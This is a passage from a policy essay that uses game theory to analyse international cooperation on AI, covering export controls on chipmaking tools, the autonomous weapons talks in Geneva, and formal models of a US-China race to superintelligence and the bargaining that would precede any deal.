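CoCom ended after the Soviet Union collapsed. The reasons Lipson lists are worries about national competitiveness, a wish not to hold back market reforms in the former communist states, and a feeling that the United States had dominated the committee. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, started in 1996 with 33 states, and each decides for itself which exports to license. The United States had wanted to launch it without Russia, which was selling arms to Iran, but gave way when the Europeans insisted on including Russia.

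Lipson argues that shared norms and how states saw their own roles mattered more in this change than security analysts would expect. If so, payoffs can't fully explain the change.

### The Netherlands, Japan and the chip machines

The United States now has a similar problem with the machines that make advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and Japanese companies make many of the other tools a chip factory needs. If American companies alone stopped selling to China, Chinese factories could buy some of the same equipment elsewhere.

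In 2019 the Dutch government blocked sales of EUV machines to China under American pressure, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese companies kept buying ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. In October 2022 the United States introduced its own broad export controls and urged its allies to match them. In 2023 Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands began requiring them for some DUV machines.

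The United States' main means of pressure is the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which it claims the right to control goods made abroad with American technology. When it extended the rule to more chipmaking tools in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which already had their own controls. The exemption worked as a reward, but the United States gave up almost nothing by granting it, because it only relieved the two allies of a threat the United States had itself created.

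Many in Congress want the allies to go further. In April 2026 four senators, two from each party, introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, describes how it would work. Washington would first try to negotiate comparable controls with its allies. It would have 150 days, extendable by up to 90, to determine whether this had succeeded. If diplomacy had failed and more delay would materially harm American security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict certain foreign-made equipment itself. The restrictions would cover repairs and software updates at designated Chinese factories as well as new machines.

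The deadline makes the threat more believable, since officials negotiating with the Dutch could say that the law leaves them little choice. They would still have some discretion, because they would have to judge whether they had exhausted diplomacy and how much harm a delay would do. Presidents used similar discretion under the Battle Act to avoid punishing anyone.

The Dutch government rejected the bill in November, partly on grounds of sovereignty (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). On 25 November the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing that his government was trying to stop the bill from passing. Congress had not yet passed it, but its sponsors expected to get it into the annual defence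 bill.

We should expect roughly this response from a follower facing a penalty with no payment attached. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1% in 2025, and the MATCH Act could put up to $9 billion of sales at risk. Lost sales are only part of the objection. CoCom's secrecy and unanimity let European governments restrict trade without appearing to take orders. The MATCH Act, despite the word "multilateral" in its name, would let Washington act publicly after an ally had refused.

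ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, who has an obvious interest in the matter, has argued that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. If he is right, the bargain would become less valuable to the leader over time. In the game, if joint controls were worth 3.8 to the leader instead of 5, the leader would pay at most 0.8, which would not cover the follower's loss of 1 from joining.

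### Safety or rivalry?

The case for export controls on chips rests mostly on rivalry with China. The Senate bill's stated concern is that advanced computing, including AI, is increasingly important to military power, and it names Huawei and two other Chinese companies. China is not a party to the controls, and they don't require American or allied companies to develop AI more carefully. They could still make AI safer if they slowed a developer that would otherwise have taken dangerous risks, or gave governments more time to prepare. They could also give the United States something to trade for Chinese restraint.

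IO+ pointed out that the United States has also let Nvidia sell some chips to China. That is easier to explain if the government is balancing security against sales than if it controls exports only for safety.

The chip controls are therefore good evidence of how a leader builds a coalition, but they do little to show that states can cooperate on AI safety. They may even make that cooperation harder by adding to the Chinese distrust evident at the Geneva talks.

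### States without frontier AI

Many poorer countries are also suspicious of talk of AI safety. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation worked on the team that negotiated the UN's Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. She told the podcast *Global Dispatches* that developing countries had pushed back against such talk, and that some asked whether "safety" was a way to deny them access to a powerful technology. They worried about a repeat of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five states kept their nuclear weapons and the other members agreed to go without in return for help with civilian nuclear energy.

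A government can reasonably doubt that it should adopt a safety rule that frontier states want. Suppose those states wanted every country with a large data centre to check who was renting computers there and to refuse customers who might misuse a dangerous model. The host country would have to hire inspectors and might lose business, while the whole world would share the benefit. A government that is still trying to connect its schools to the internet could easily prefer to leave the job to someone else.

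Dwan sees signs of change, as more governments now agree that they should discuss safety and risk management. She described this as very recent.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a fund that could work as a side payment. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he called for $3 billion to help developing countries build skills, data and affordable computing power. According to News' *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations* (2026), he said this was less than 1% of the annual revenue of a single technology company. He warned that without investment many countries would be "logged out of the AI age", as The Tribune's *AI future can’t be dictated by a few countries or billionaires* (2026) also reported.

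There is no clear sign that any government has pledged money to the fund. Even if it raised the full $3 billion, an equal split among 130 developing countries would give each about $23 million, enough to train people and rent some computing power but not to build anything close to a frontier data centre.

Guterres also did not present the fund as a payment for accepting safety rules. In a speech at the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July, he called for worldwide controls on AI and for better access for the billions of people who lack it (Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026)). Calling for both does not make either a condition of the other. A country could take the money and ignore the controls, in which case the fund would be ordinary development aid.

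Making the money conditional would turn it into a side payment in the strict sense, but it might confirm the suspicion that access depends on accepting safety measures. A fund that gave recipients real votes would probably ease that suspicion, for the same reason that CoCom's members liked unanimity. Donors would then have less control over whether their money improved safety.

### When the weak want restraint from the strong

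In the usual suasion problem, a powerful state wants a rule and can offer other states something in return for accepting it. In AI, weaker states often want the powerful ones to restrain themselves and have much less to offer in return.

Suppose a frontier state would lose 4 units from restraint, and 100 weaker states would each gain 0.1. Together the weaker states would gain 10, so in principle they could pay the frontier state 5 and still come out ahead. But each would have to contribute 0.05 towards a benefit it would receive anyway if the others paid, so each has an incentive not to contribute. The weaker states must therefore solve a collaboration problem among themselves before they can pay the frontier state for restraint.

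Penalties are no easier for weaker states to use. A small country that banned American AI services would harm itself more than it harmed the United States. A large market such as the European Union has more leverage, and a treaty could use trade penalties to combine the markets of many members. Most weaker states instead rely on persuasion and UN votes, which can embarrass a powerful government but do not directly affect what it can build.

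### Deadlock

Now suppose that joining is worth only 1 to the follower instead of 3. The follower then loses 3 by joining, while the leader still gains only 2, so any payment large enough to persuade the follower would exceed the leader's gain. This is deadlock, in which at least one necessary party prefers no agreement to the agreement on offer.

Two rivals can also be deadlocked even if neither is a leader. If each ranks the outcomes T > P > R > S, it prefers mutual freedom (P) to mutual restraint (R). Let T = 4, P = 3, R = 2 and S = 1. Permanent mutual restraint is then worth 2 / (1 − d) to each state, and permanent mutual freedom is worth 3 / (1 − d), which is higher for every value of d. Perfect inspection would not change either value.

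A state's refusal blocks a rule only if its participation is necessary. If Iceland refuses a limit on training runs, the others can go ahead without it, but they can't go ahead without the United States or China. A refusal also applies only to the rule on offer, so a state that rejects a ban may still accept a weaker rule.

### The autonomous weapons talks

Lethal autonomous weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots", can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. A UN expert raised concerns about them in 2013, and in 2014 governments began discussing them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus.

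The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed that it launch negotiations on a legally binding instrument. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, reported that around 100 countries supported binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

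The conference instead gave a group of government experts two more years to work out an instrument. In 2028 the group will recommend what legal form the instrument should take. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the way to a binding agreement was "still open; it's not closed", according to A News. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, complained that states had agreed to keep talking for the fourteenth year, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV.

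The result includes some progress. The experts had already reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument, on condition that they left its legal nature open. So the military powers will discuss what such rules might contain, but they have not agreed to be bound by them.

### Deadlock, fear of cheating or the consensus rule?

The consensus rule is the most obvious explanation, because it let three states block what about 100 others wanted. A news report, citing a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, said that more than 95 countries spoke in favor of a treaty. That would be about three quarters of the convention's parties, enough to win most votes if the convention decided by vote.

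A majority vote would not have bound the opponents, however, because the convention's specific rules are in separate protocols and each state chooses which to accept. A majority could have produced a protocol on autonomous weapons, and the United States, Russia and Israel could have declined to join it. The consensus rule helps to explain why there is no text, but not why those governments don't want one.

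Governments that oppose a treaty against autonomous weapons might fear cheating. Whether a drone waits for a person's approval before attacking can depend on a software setting, so an inspector who examined it one day would know little about how an army would use it the next. A government that would gladly give up these weapons if its enemies did the same might still refuse a treaty that nobody could check.

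Some of the reported reasons for opposition do not fit a prisoners' dilemma well. Opposing governments argue that existing humanitarian law is already adequate, so no new rule is needed, with or without inspectors. The Associated Press wrote that the United States and Russia want more freedom to develop the weapons. That is harder to interpret, since a state in a prisoners' dilemma also wants that freedom for itself. But such a state should at least be willing to explore a binding rule with good verification, and the opponents refused a mandate to negotiate any binding rule. They may have judged that good verification was impossible and that talks would waste their time, though news reports don't show them making that case.

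Deadlock seems to best explain the positions of the United States and Russia, at least on the agreement offered in 2026. Events that week also fit this explanation. Trump reached his understanding with Xi on human control of military AI two days before the conference closed, yet his government opposed binding rules on nearly the same subject. His administration apparently could accept the principle as long as it was not binding.

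### A treaty outside the convention

The supporters could leave the convention and write a treaty without the military powers, and they have enough votes to start one. In October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an autonomous weapons instrument. The resolution had the backing of 163 states, many more than the 95 or so that spoke for a treaty in Geneva, partly because the UN has 193 members and the convention has 128. Some governments may also be more willing to vote for a resolution than to sign any treaty that results.

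When talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons produced only weak rules on landmines, campaigners worked with willing states to negotiate a ban outside it, which was signed in 1997. They did the same for cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Supporters argue that the bans still created a stigma that made the weapons harder to sell, finance and use, even for some countries that had not joined.

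The landmine ban also shows how such a treaty can weaken. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving it, because they feared a Russian attack and wanted mines on their borders. They may have been sincere when they joined, but giving up mines when Russia had not done so had become much more dangerous for them, and the treaty could not reassure them about a country that was not a party to it.

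A ban on autonomous weapons would face that difficulty from the start. Armies increasingly value autonomy in drones, partly because an enemy can jam the radio link to a human pilot. The treaty would require little of a state such as Panama, which has no army, and a great deal of a state that expected to fight an opponent with autonomous drones. It might therefore attract many signatures at first from states that had no plans to build the weapons.

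A rival treaty could still help. A clear definition of human control would give soldiers, engineers and courts a standard to work with, and members could refuse to supply parts for weapons that failed to meet it. But the supporters might lose their best chance to negotiate with the United States and Russia, which have agreed to keep talking inside the convention until 2028 and could use the new treaty as an excuse to stop.

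## Which problem the race to superintelligence poses

Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, meaning an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive work. The United States and China therefore have to guess how much they would gain by building one first, and how much they would lose if they couldn't control it. By contrast, governments that argue about autonomous weapons can look at drones that already exist.

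People who want their country to race usually see the situation as a prisoners' dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, summarizes their argument that if their country doesn't build superintelligence, a rival will, and that would be worse. Critics of racing think the situation is closer to a stag hunt, in which each state would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. Both camps can agree that joint restraint is better than an all-out race (R > P). They disagree about whether a state would do even better by racing while its rival held back (T > R).

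### The first formal model

Formal work on this question started with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI causes no disaster.

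A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is enmity. When e equals 1, the team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and one leads by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the laggard can overtake only by setting its own safety level just below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If the laggard lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking is better when s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e, so the leader can't raise its safety level above Δ/e without giving the laggard a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and e at 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If e is 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4, which lowers the chance of disaster to 60%.

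These risks are so high because the model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so the direction of the effects is more informative than the size of the risks. Less hostility and a longer lead make the race safer. More knowledge can make it more dangerous, because a team that knows how close its rivals are also knows how much safety it must give up. This complicates arms control, which usually requires each side to learn more about the other.

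One argument for racing is that a longer lead would give the United States time to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in 2024, writing that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung object that this assumes China would not attack before the United States finished, and that an American government would choose to spend its lead on safety.

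### Would a lone racer be better off?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the main premises of the case for racing but argue that these premises count against racing. The premises are that the first state to build a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival.

If a superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear weapons, that country would have a strong reason to attack a rival's project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a state to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would have nobody to race against. It might keep the project secret, but the large data centres involved are hard to hide. Or its rivals might expect to win the race themselves, but then the race would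 be too close for anyone to spend much time on safety. Spying could also let a rival erase the lead, and security tight enough to prevent that would give the rival more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman also think the premises make loss of control more likely. A state could gain a decisive advantage only if its AI improved very quickly, since otherwise its rivals would keep up or intervene. But rapid improvement would leave little time to develop ways to control it. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system might be able to use it to seize power at home.

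They conclude that each state would rather hold back if the other did, and illustrate this with payoffs of R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. Their table gives this ranking only if the first number in each cell belongs to the column player. By the formula for p*, a state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 9 chance that the other will. Inspections could then be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

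The argument is weakest where it assigns a low value to T, the payoff to a state that builds a superintelligence while its rival holds back. Much of the danger of losing control comes from haste, and that state could take its time. It would need to fear an attack only if the rival noticed the project and was willing to strike a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking to stop work that looked harmless, though they think the risk would grow if the other side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. The domestic danger may also deter leaders less than it should, because the people who decide whether to race may expect to gain power themselves.

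Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state builds superintelligence despite fearing catastrophe. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, building is the safer choice. An agreement would change this only if it cut the chance of China building one to below 10%.

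### Does the winner take everything?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum move from the prisoners' dilemma to the stag hunt by changing one payoff at a time.

| Assumption added | R | T | P | S | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the case for racing) | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Collaboration |
| A mutual race is very dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Collaboration |
| Winning may not bring decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | On the border |
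| Cooperation has large benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Assurance |

Only the order of the payoffs matters. Making a mutual race more dangerous lowers its payoff, P, from 2 to 1, but the game is still a prisoners' dilemma because the payoff for racing alone, T, is still greater than the payoff for mutual restraint, R. Even a true warning that the race could end in catastrophe may therefore give neither state a reason to stop.

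The exception is a catastrophe so bad that a state would rather let its rival win than race too, a possibility Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open. Both states racing (P) would then be worse for a state than holding back alone (S). If racing alone (T) were still better than both holding back (R), the two states would be playing chicken.

Whether T should fall depends on what winning would bring. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would bring a decisive advantage, first because a state might have to be many steps ahead of its rivals to dominate them. Such a lead may be hard to keep, because pushing the frontier forward can be harder than catching up, and current security can't stop a determined government from stealing a model. A rival falling behind could also sabotage the leader's data centres.

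Some analysts worry that a superintelligence could find and destroy another country's submarines and mobile missiles. Rendall and colleagues report that James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that countermeasures could prevent this. Nobody can yet test whether countermeasures would work, and a government might not want to rely on them.

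People who favour racing can reply that AI may soon improve itself so quickly that a small lead becomes a huge one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid improvement would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the AI, and a state can't use an AI it doesn't control to dominate others. A government that trusted its engineers to keep control would probably find this less worrying.

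Another argument for racing is that safety research needs powerful models, both as subjects and as research tools, so slowing down would also slow progress on safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept some of this but point out that much safety research aims to find out when a model is too dangerous to develop further or release. That knowledge is of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop.

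R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, finally rises from 3 to 5 because cooperation is expected to reduce other risks, including war. This increase produces a stag hunt. Without it, R would equal T, the payoff for racing while the other state holds back, and a state would hold back only if it were certain that the other would too. The case for a stag hunt therefore depends on cooperation working well, which critics of cooperation doubt.

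### A model that contains both games

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that can produce either game. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two members of the team belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Leonard Dung co-wrote this paper, *Against racing to AGI*, and Rendall and colleagues' paper, so the three are not independent.

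In the model, each of two states either pauses or races. Four quantities determine their payoffs:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far one state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is measured against the value of a safe win, so a C of 3 means that a catastrophe would be three times as bad as a safe win would be good.
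- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how far chance can upset the leader's advantage.

If a state that races wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that hurts both states equally, a risk that is absent if a state that pauses wins. Even with a pause, one of the states still builds superintelligence in the end.

Each state has two thresholds. If C is above the joint-pause threshold, the state prefers to pause when its rival pauses. If C is above the lone-pause threshold, it prefers to pause even when its rival races. Let q be the chance that the rival wins when both make the same choice, and let exp stand for the exponential function. The thresholds are

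joint pause: C = (W / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

lone pause: C = (0.85W / 0.15) × (exp(0.15/σ) − 1) × q − 1.

Suppose the states are equally advanced (q = 1/2), with σ = 0.1 and W = 1. A state that races against a pausing rival then wins 82% of the time instead of 50%. The joint-pause threshold is about 1.59 and the lone-pause threshold about 8.86. The table shows each state's expected payoffs for three values of C, and then for a lower W.

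| W | C | R (both pause) | T (races alone) | P (both race) | S (pauses alone) | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Preemption |
| 1 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 | Trust |
| 1 | 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Safe harmony |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.27 | Trust |

When C is 1, both states race, as in any prisoners' dilemma. When C is 3, a joint pause becomes stable, but a race is still stable too. When C is 10, each state pauses regardless of what the other does.

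Lowering W to 0.7 reduces the thresholds to 0.81 and 5.91, so a joint pause becomes stable even with C at 1. Stability does not make a pause likely, however, because with these payoffs a state should pause only if it is about 85% confident that the other will. With W at 1 and C at 3, it needs to be about 48% confident. A government just past the joint-pause threshold will therefore still race if it seriously doubts that its rival will pause.

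The fourth world, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion, requires a gap between the states. If Δ is 0.2, the leader wins 88% of the time when both make the same choice. With W at 1 and C at 3, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, but the laggard races because racing gives it a chance to overtake.

| World | What happens | Closest type of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harmony | Both pause | None, since neither needs an agreement |
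| Preemption | Both race | Usually collaboration |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on confidence | Assurance |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Suasion |

Preemption is usually a collaboration problem, but not always, because one state may race only because the other does. With the same gap and C at 1, the leader would pause if the laggard did, but the laggard races regardless, so the leader races too. Better inspections would not help, because they would only confirm that the laggard was racing.

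Subversion resembles the export-control problem, in which a leader restrains itself and a follower doesn't. By racing, the laggard raises its payoff from 0.12 to 0.15, while the leader's falls from 0.88 to 0.45. If we can compare the two states' payoffs, the leader loses far more than the laggard gains, so it could compensate the laggard for stopping and still come out well ahead. It could offer a share of the benefits of superintelligence, which would lower W. If W fell to 0.7, the laggard would pause and the subversion world would become safe harmony. But the laggard would have to believe that the leader would still share the benefits after winning.

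### How much depends on the assumptions

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. They cite median estimates of about 5% for human extinction, a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes, and an older survey that put the risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31%. Within that range, 15% is a reasonable choice, but the surveys cover the danger from advanced AI in general, while the model requires an estimate of how much danger a state adds by racing.

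The model also uses the 15% risk to set how much speed a state gains by racing. Lowering the risk to 5% shrinks that speed advantage too, and the joint-pause threshold for two equal states rises from 1.59 to 2.93. With the same 5% risk but the original speed advantage, the threshold rises to 6.77. A government that thought it could cut corners at little risk would therefore have to fear catastrophe very strongly before it agreed to pause.

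Doubling σ to 0.2 instead lowers the thresholds to 0.76 and 2.16. Somebody always wins in Roussel and colleagues' formula, so σ measures uncertainty about who will win, although they describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. If engineers find a clear route to superintelligence, σ should fall, and restraint would become harder just as the technology came within reach.

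A less obvious assumption is that a joint pause removes the risk of catastrophe without changing either state's chance of winning. If both race, each state's payoff is 0.85R − 0.15C, which is always less than the R it gets from a joint pause. Deadlock is therefore impossible in this model, although it may well describe Washington's position.

A pause would require countries to give up a lot of income and military tools, because AI provides both long before anyone builds a superintelligence. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the think tank RAND, presents a model that includes these returns, along with states' beliefs about costs and about when AGI will arrive. A state that expects AGI in 30 years would give up decades of returns by pausing, while one that expects it next year would give up very little.

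Even fairly modest interim returns can change the type of problem. If we add them to the trust example above, where C is 3, and each state forgoes more than 0.17 by pausing, T becomes greater than R and the game is a prisoners' dilemma. If each forgoes more than about 0.53, P is also greater than R and the states are deadlocked.

The choice between pausing and racing also leaves out other options. Roussel and colleagues suggest a third, in which a state keeps developing AI but spends more on safety. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled attacks, rather than try to win the race or restrict progress. If those defences worked, losing the race would be less disastrous, so W would fall without any agreement with China.

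The model has only two players, who choose once. Roussel and colleagues expect more players to make a pause harder to sustain. Repeated choices could make it easier, as long as no one wins before the other side can respond. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) suggests that the risks of misuse, misalignment (AI with goals its makers did not intend) and proliferation could build up over time and create conditions for cooperation.

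The model also treats each state as a single rational actor. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American president may put winning elections ahead of the country's long-term interests. The president would then give a catastrophe decades away less weight than it has in the country's payoffs.

### What players do in simulations

Simulation games use human players instead of these formulas. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Participants play governments and companies, such as the United States, China, Alphabet and Baidu, and compete to develop AI that would transform the world.

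Several teams often reached that goal at the same time, so no single winner took everything. Players stole each other's models in many sessions, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would expect. Teams usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winning bloc from deploying its system, which supports Katzke and Futerman's warning about war. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation, but players found it hard to trust agreements, and deception was common.

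These patterns are what the game's three senior facilitators, who are also the paper's lead authors, recalled in a structured exercise, not counts of what happened in each session. The game is also meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and its rules make transformative AI attainable. Players had less to lose from ordering a strike on a data centre than real leaders would, so the frequency of war in these sessions is weak evidence of its real probability.

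*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a different kind of exercise, run by RAND, in which participants consider how the United States should respond to a crisis on the way to transformative AI, with someone playing the national security adviser. We may learn from such exercises how Americans reason about the race, but not how Chinese leaders would see the same crisis.

### Which game leaders think they are playing

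Governments act on the payoffs they believe they face, and those beliefs can differ. Suppose Washington and Beijing are equally advanced and both put C at 1, but Washington thinks the winner takes everything (W = 1) while Beijing thinks the winner's advantage is small (W = 0.3). By Roussel and colleagues' formula, Washington faces a prisoners' dilemma and races whatever Beijing does. Beijing's payoffs are R = 0.85, T = 0.70, P = 0.57 and S = 0.55, so it has an assurance problem and would pause if Washington did. Since Washington won't, Beijing races too.

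An American observer could take Beijing's conduct as proof that China always wanted to race. The obstacle is Washington's belief about what winning would bring, so more inspections in China would not solve the problem.

Different beliefs about danger can have a similar effect. If one state puts C at 10 and the other at 1, the worried state pauses and the other races, even though neither is ahead. Frightening only one government is therefore not enough to produce a joint pause, and may let the other pull ahead.

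Roussel and colleagues think that perceived danger is rising. Their evidence includes a 2023 letter with over 30,000 signatures calling for a six-month pause, and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. They also mention the declaration that 28 countries signed at a 2023 summit in Britain and the safety institutes that governments then created.

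Most of this evidence concerns researchers and the American public, and some of the official measures have not lasted. Roussel and colleagues cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

Greater fear does not necessarily raise C either, because C is measured relative to the value of winning. If a leader comes to see superintelligence as twice as dangerous and three times as valuable, C falls. Powerful new models may well make superintelligence seem both more dangerous and more valuable. Alarm over Mythos helped revive US-China talks in 2026, but the model also showed what a country might gain by being ahead.

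Trump's public statements suggest that he sees a large prize. According to Rendall and colleagues, he wrote in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also cite a congressional commission that recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Neither is direct evidence about T and R, because someone can believe that winning matters a great deal and still prefer that nobody race.

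American policy is harder to reconcile with a winner-takes-all race. A government that expected the winner to dominate the world would hardly keep loosening its chip controls, as Washington did when it let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government might loosen them to increase sales, or to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. But the move to tighten controls in November is more consistent with a winner-takes-all race, so American policy doesn't fit any single view of the race very well.

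Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has adopted the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and that China, at least in public, is not obviously talking or behaving as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that US-associated actors have constructed and promoted nearly all of the story that China is racing. Many who promote it work in the technology industry, which would benefit from fewer rules.

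China's apparent lack of urgency could have several causes. Its leaders might think superintelligence is far off, think using AI throughout the economy matters more, be racing in secret, or want to race but lack the chips. A government that held back only for lack of chips would have T greater than R and would speed up once it had them, so its present restraint would be weak evidence of whether it would keep an agreement.

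The strongest evidence of what a government believes would be a choice that required it to give up something it values. If it believed in a decisive advantage, it would probably stop selling the best chips to its rival and put its leading laboratories under military secrecy. If it feared losing control more, it would probably make its own companies slow down for safety, even if that shrank their lead. Neither Washington nor Beijing has clearly done either. Both may be undecided, or may not think about superintelligence in these terms.

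If the United States and China are still unsure whether the other will race, talk of a race could help convince them that it will. Rendall and colleagues worry that China may feel compelled to race if it becomes convinced that the United States is already racing. This could happen even if both governments started with the payoffs of a stag hunt, because each would come to think the other less likely to hold back.

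## What the four types leave out: bargaining, numbers and domestic politics

Suppose the United States and China both preferred a joint limit on AI to a race. They would still have to agree on the limit. The United States, which is ahead, might propose that both sides stop where they are, which would preserve its lead. China might propose a common ceiling high enough for it to catch up. Each might prefer the other's plan to no deal and still refuse it for years in the hope of getting its own. A two-by-two table doesn't show this dispute because it has only one cell for "both cooperate".

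Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that nearly every attempt at international cooperation involves two problems in turn. Governments first bargain over terms, which resembles a coordination problem, and then have to enforce them, which usually resembles a prisoners' dilemma. He therefore considers it misleading to sort issues into one type or the other. He suspects that analysts struggle to choose the right two-by-two game for a case partly because such games are poor models of what leaders face. Sebenius (1992), in *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, had similarly complained that treating cooperation as a yes-or-no choice draws attention away from who gets what.

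### Why patience can delay a deal

In Fearon's model, two states can make one of two deals, and each prefers a different one. Both hold out until one gives in, and they then play a repeated prisoners' dilemma under the deal they chose.

Suppose the freeze is worth 0.7 a year to the leader and 0.3 to the follower, while the common ceiling is worth 0.3 to the leader and 0.7 to the follower. Each loses 0.5 a year until they reach a deal. Both discount future payoffs at a rate r, so a low r means a patient state, like a high d in the training-limit example.

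With r at 10% a year, getting the better deal forever is worth (0.7 − 0.3)/0.1 = 4 more than the worse one. A state that holds out is worse off by 0.8 a year, because it forgoes the 0.3 from the worse deal and also suffers the 0.5 loss. Waiting is worthwhile only if the other side gives in at a rate of at least 0.8/4 = 0.2 a year. In the equilibrium with delay, each side gives in at exactly that rate, which leaves the other indifferent between waiting and giving in. The combined rate is 0.4 a year, so the average wait is 1/0.4 = 2.5 years.

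If r falls to 5%, the prize doubles to 8 but a year's wait still costs 0.8. Each side now gives in half as often, and the average wait is five years. In general, the average wait is

(x − y) / (r(1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y))),

where x and y are the leader's yearly payoffs from its preferred deal and the other one, and c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without a deal.

Patience has the opposite effect on enforcement. Suppose a state that cheats gets 2 a year until the other side responds, after which both lose 0.5 a year forever. The state with the worse deal gets only 0.3 a year by complying, so it is more tempted to cheat. At a discount rate of r, it will comply if the other side can respond within (1/r) × ln((2 + 0.5)/(2 − 0.3)), or about 0.39/r years.

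| Discount rate (r) | Average wait for a deal | Slowest response that still deters cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 years | 0.8 years |
| 25% | 1 year | 1.5 years |
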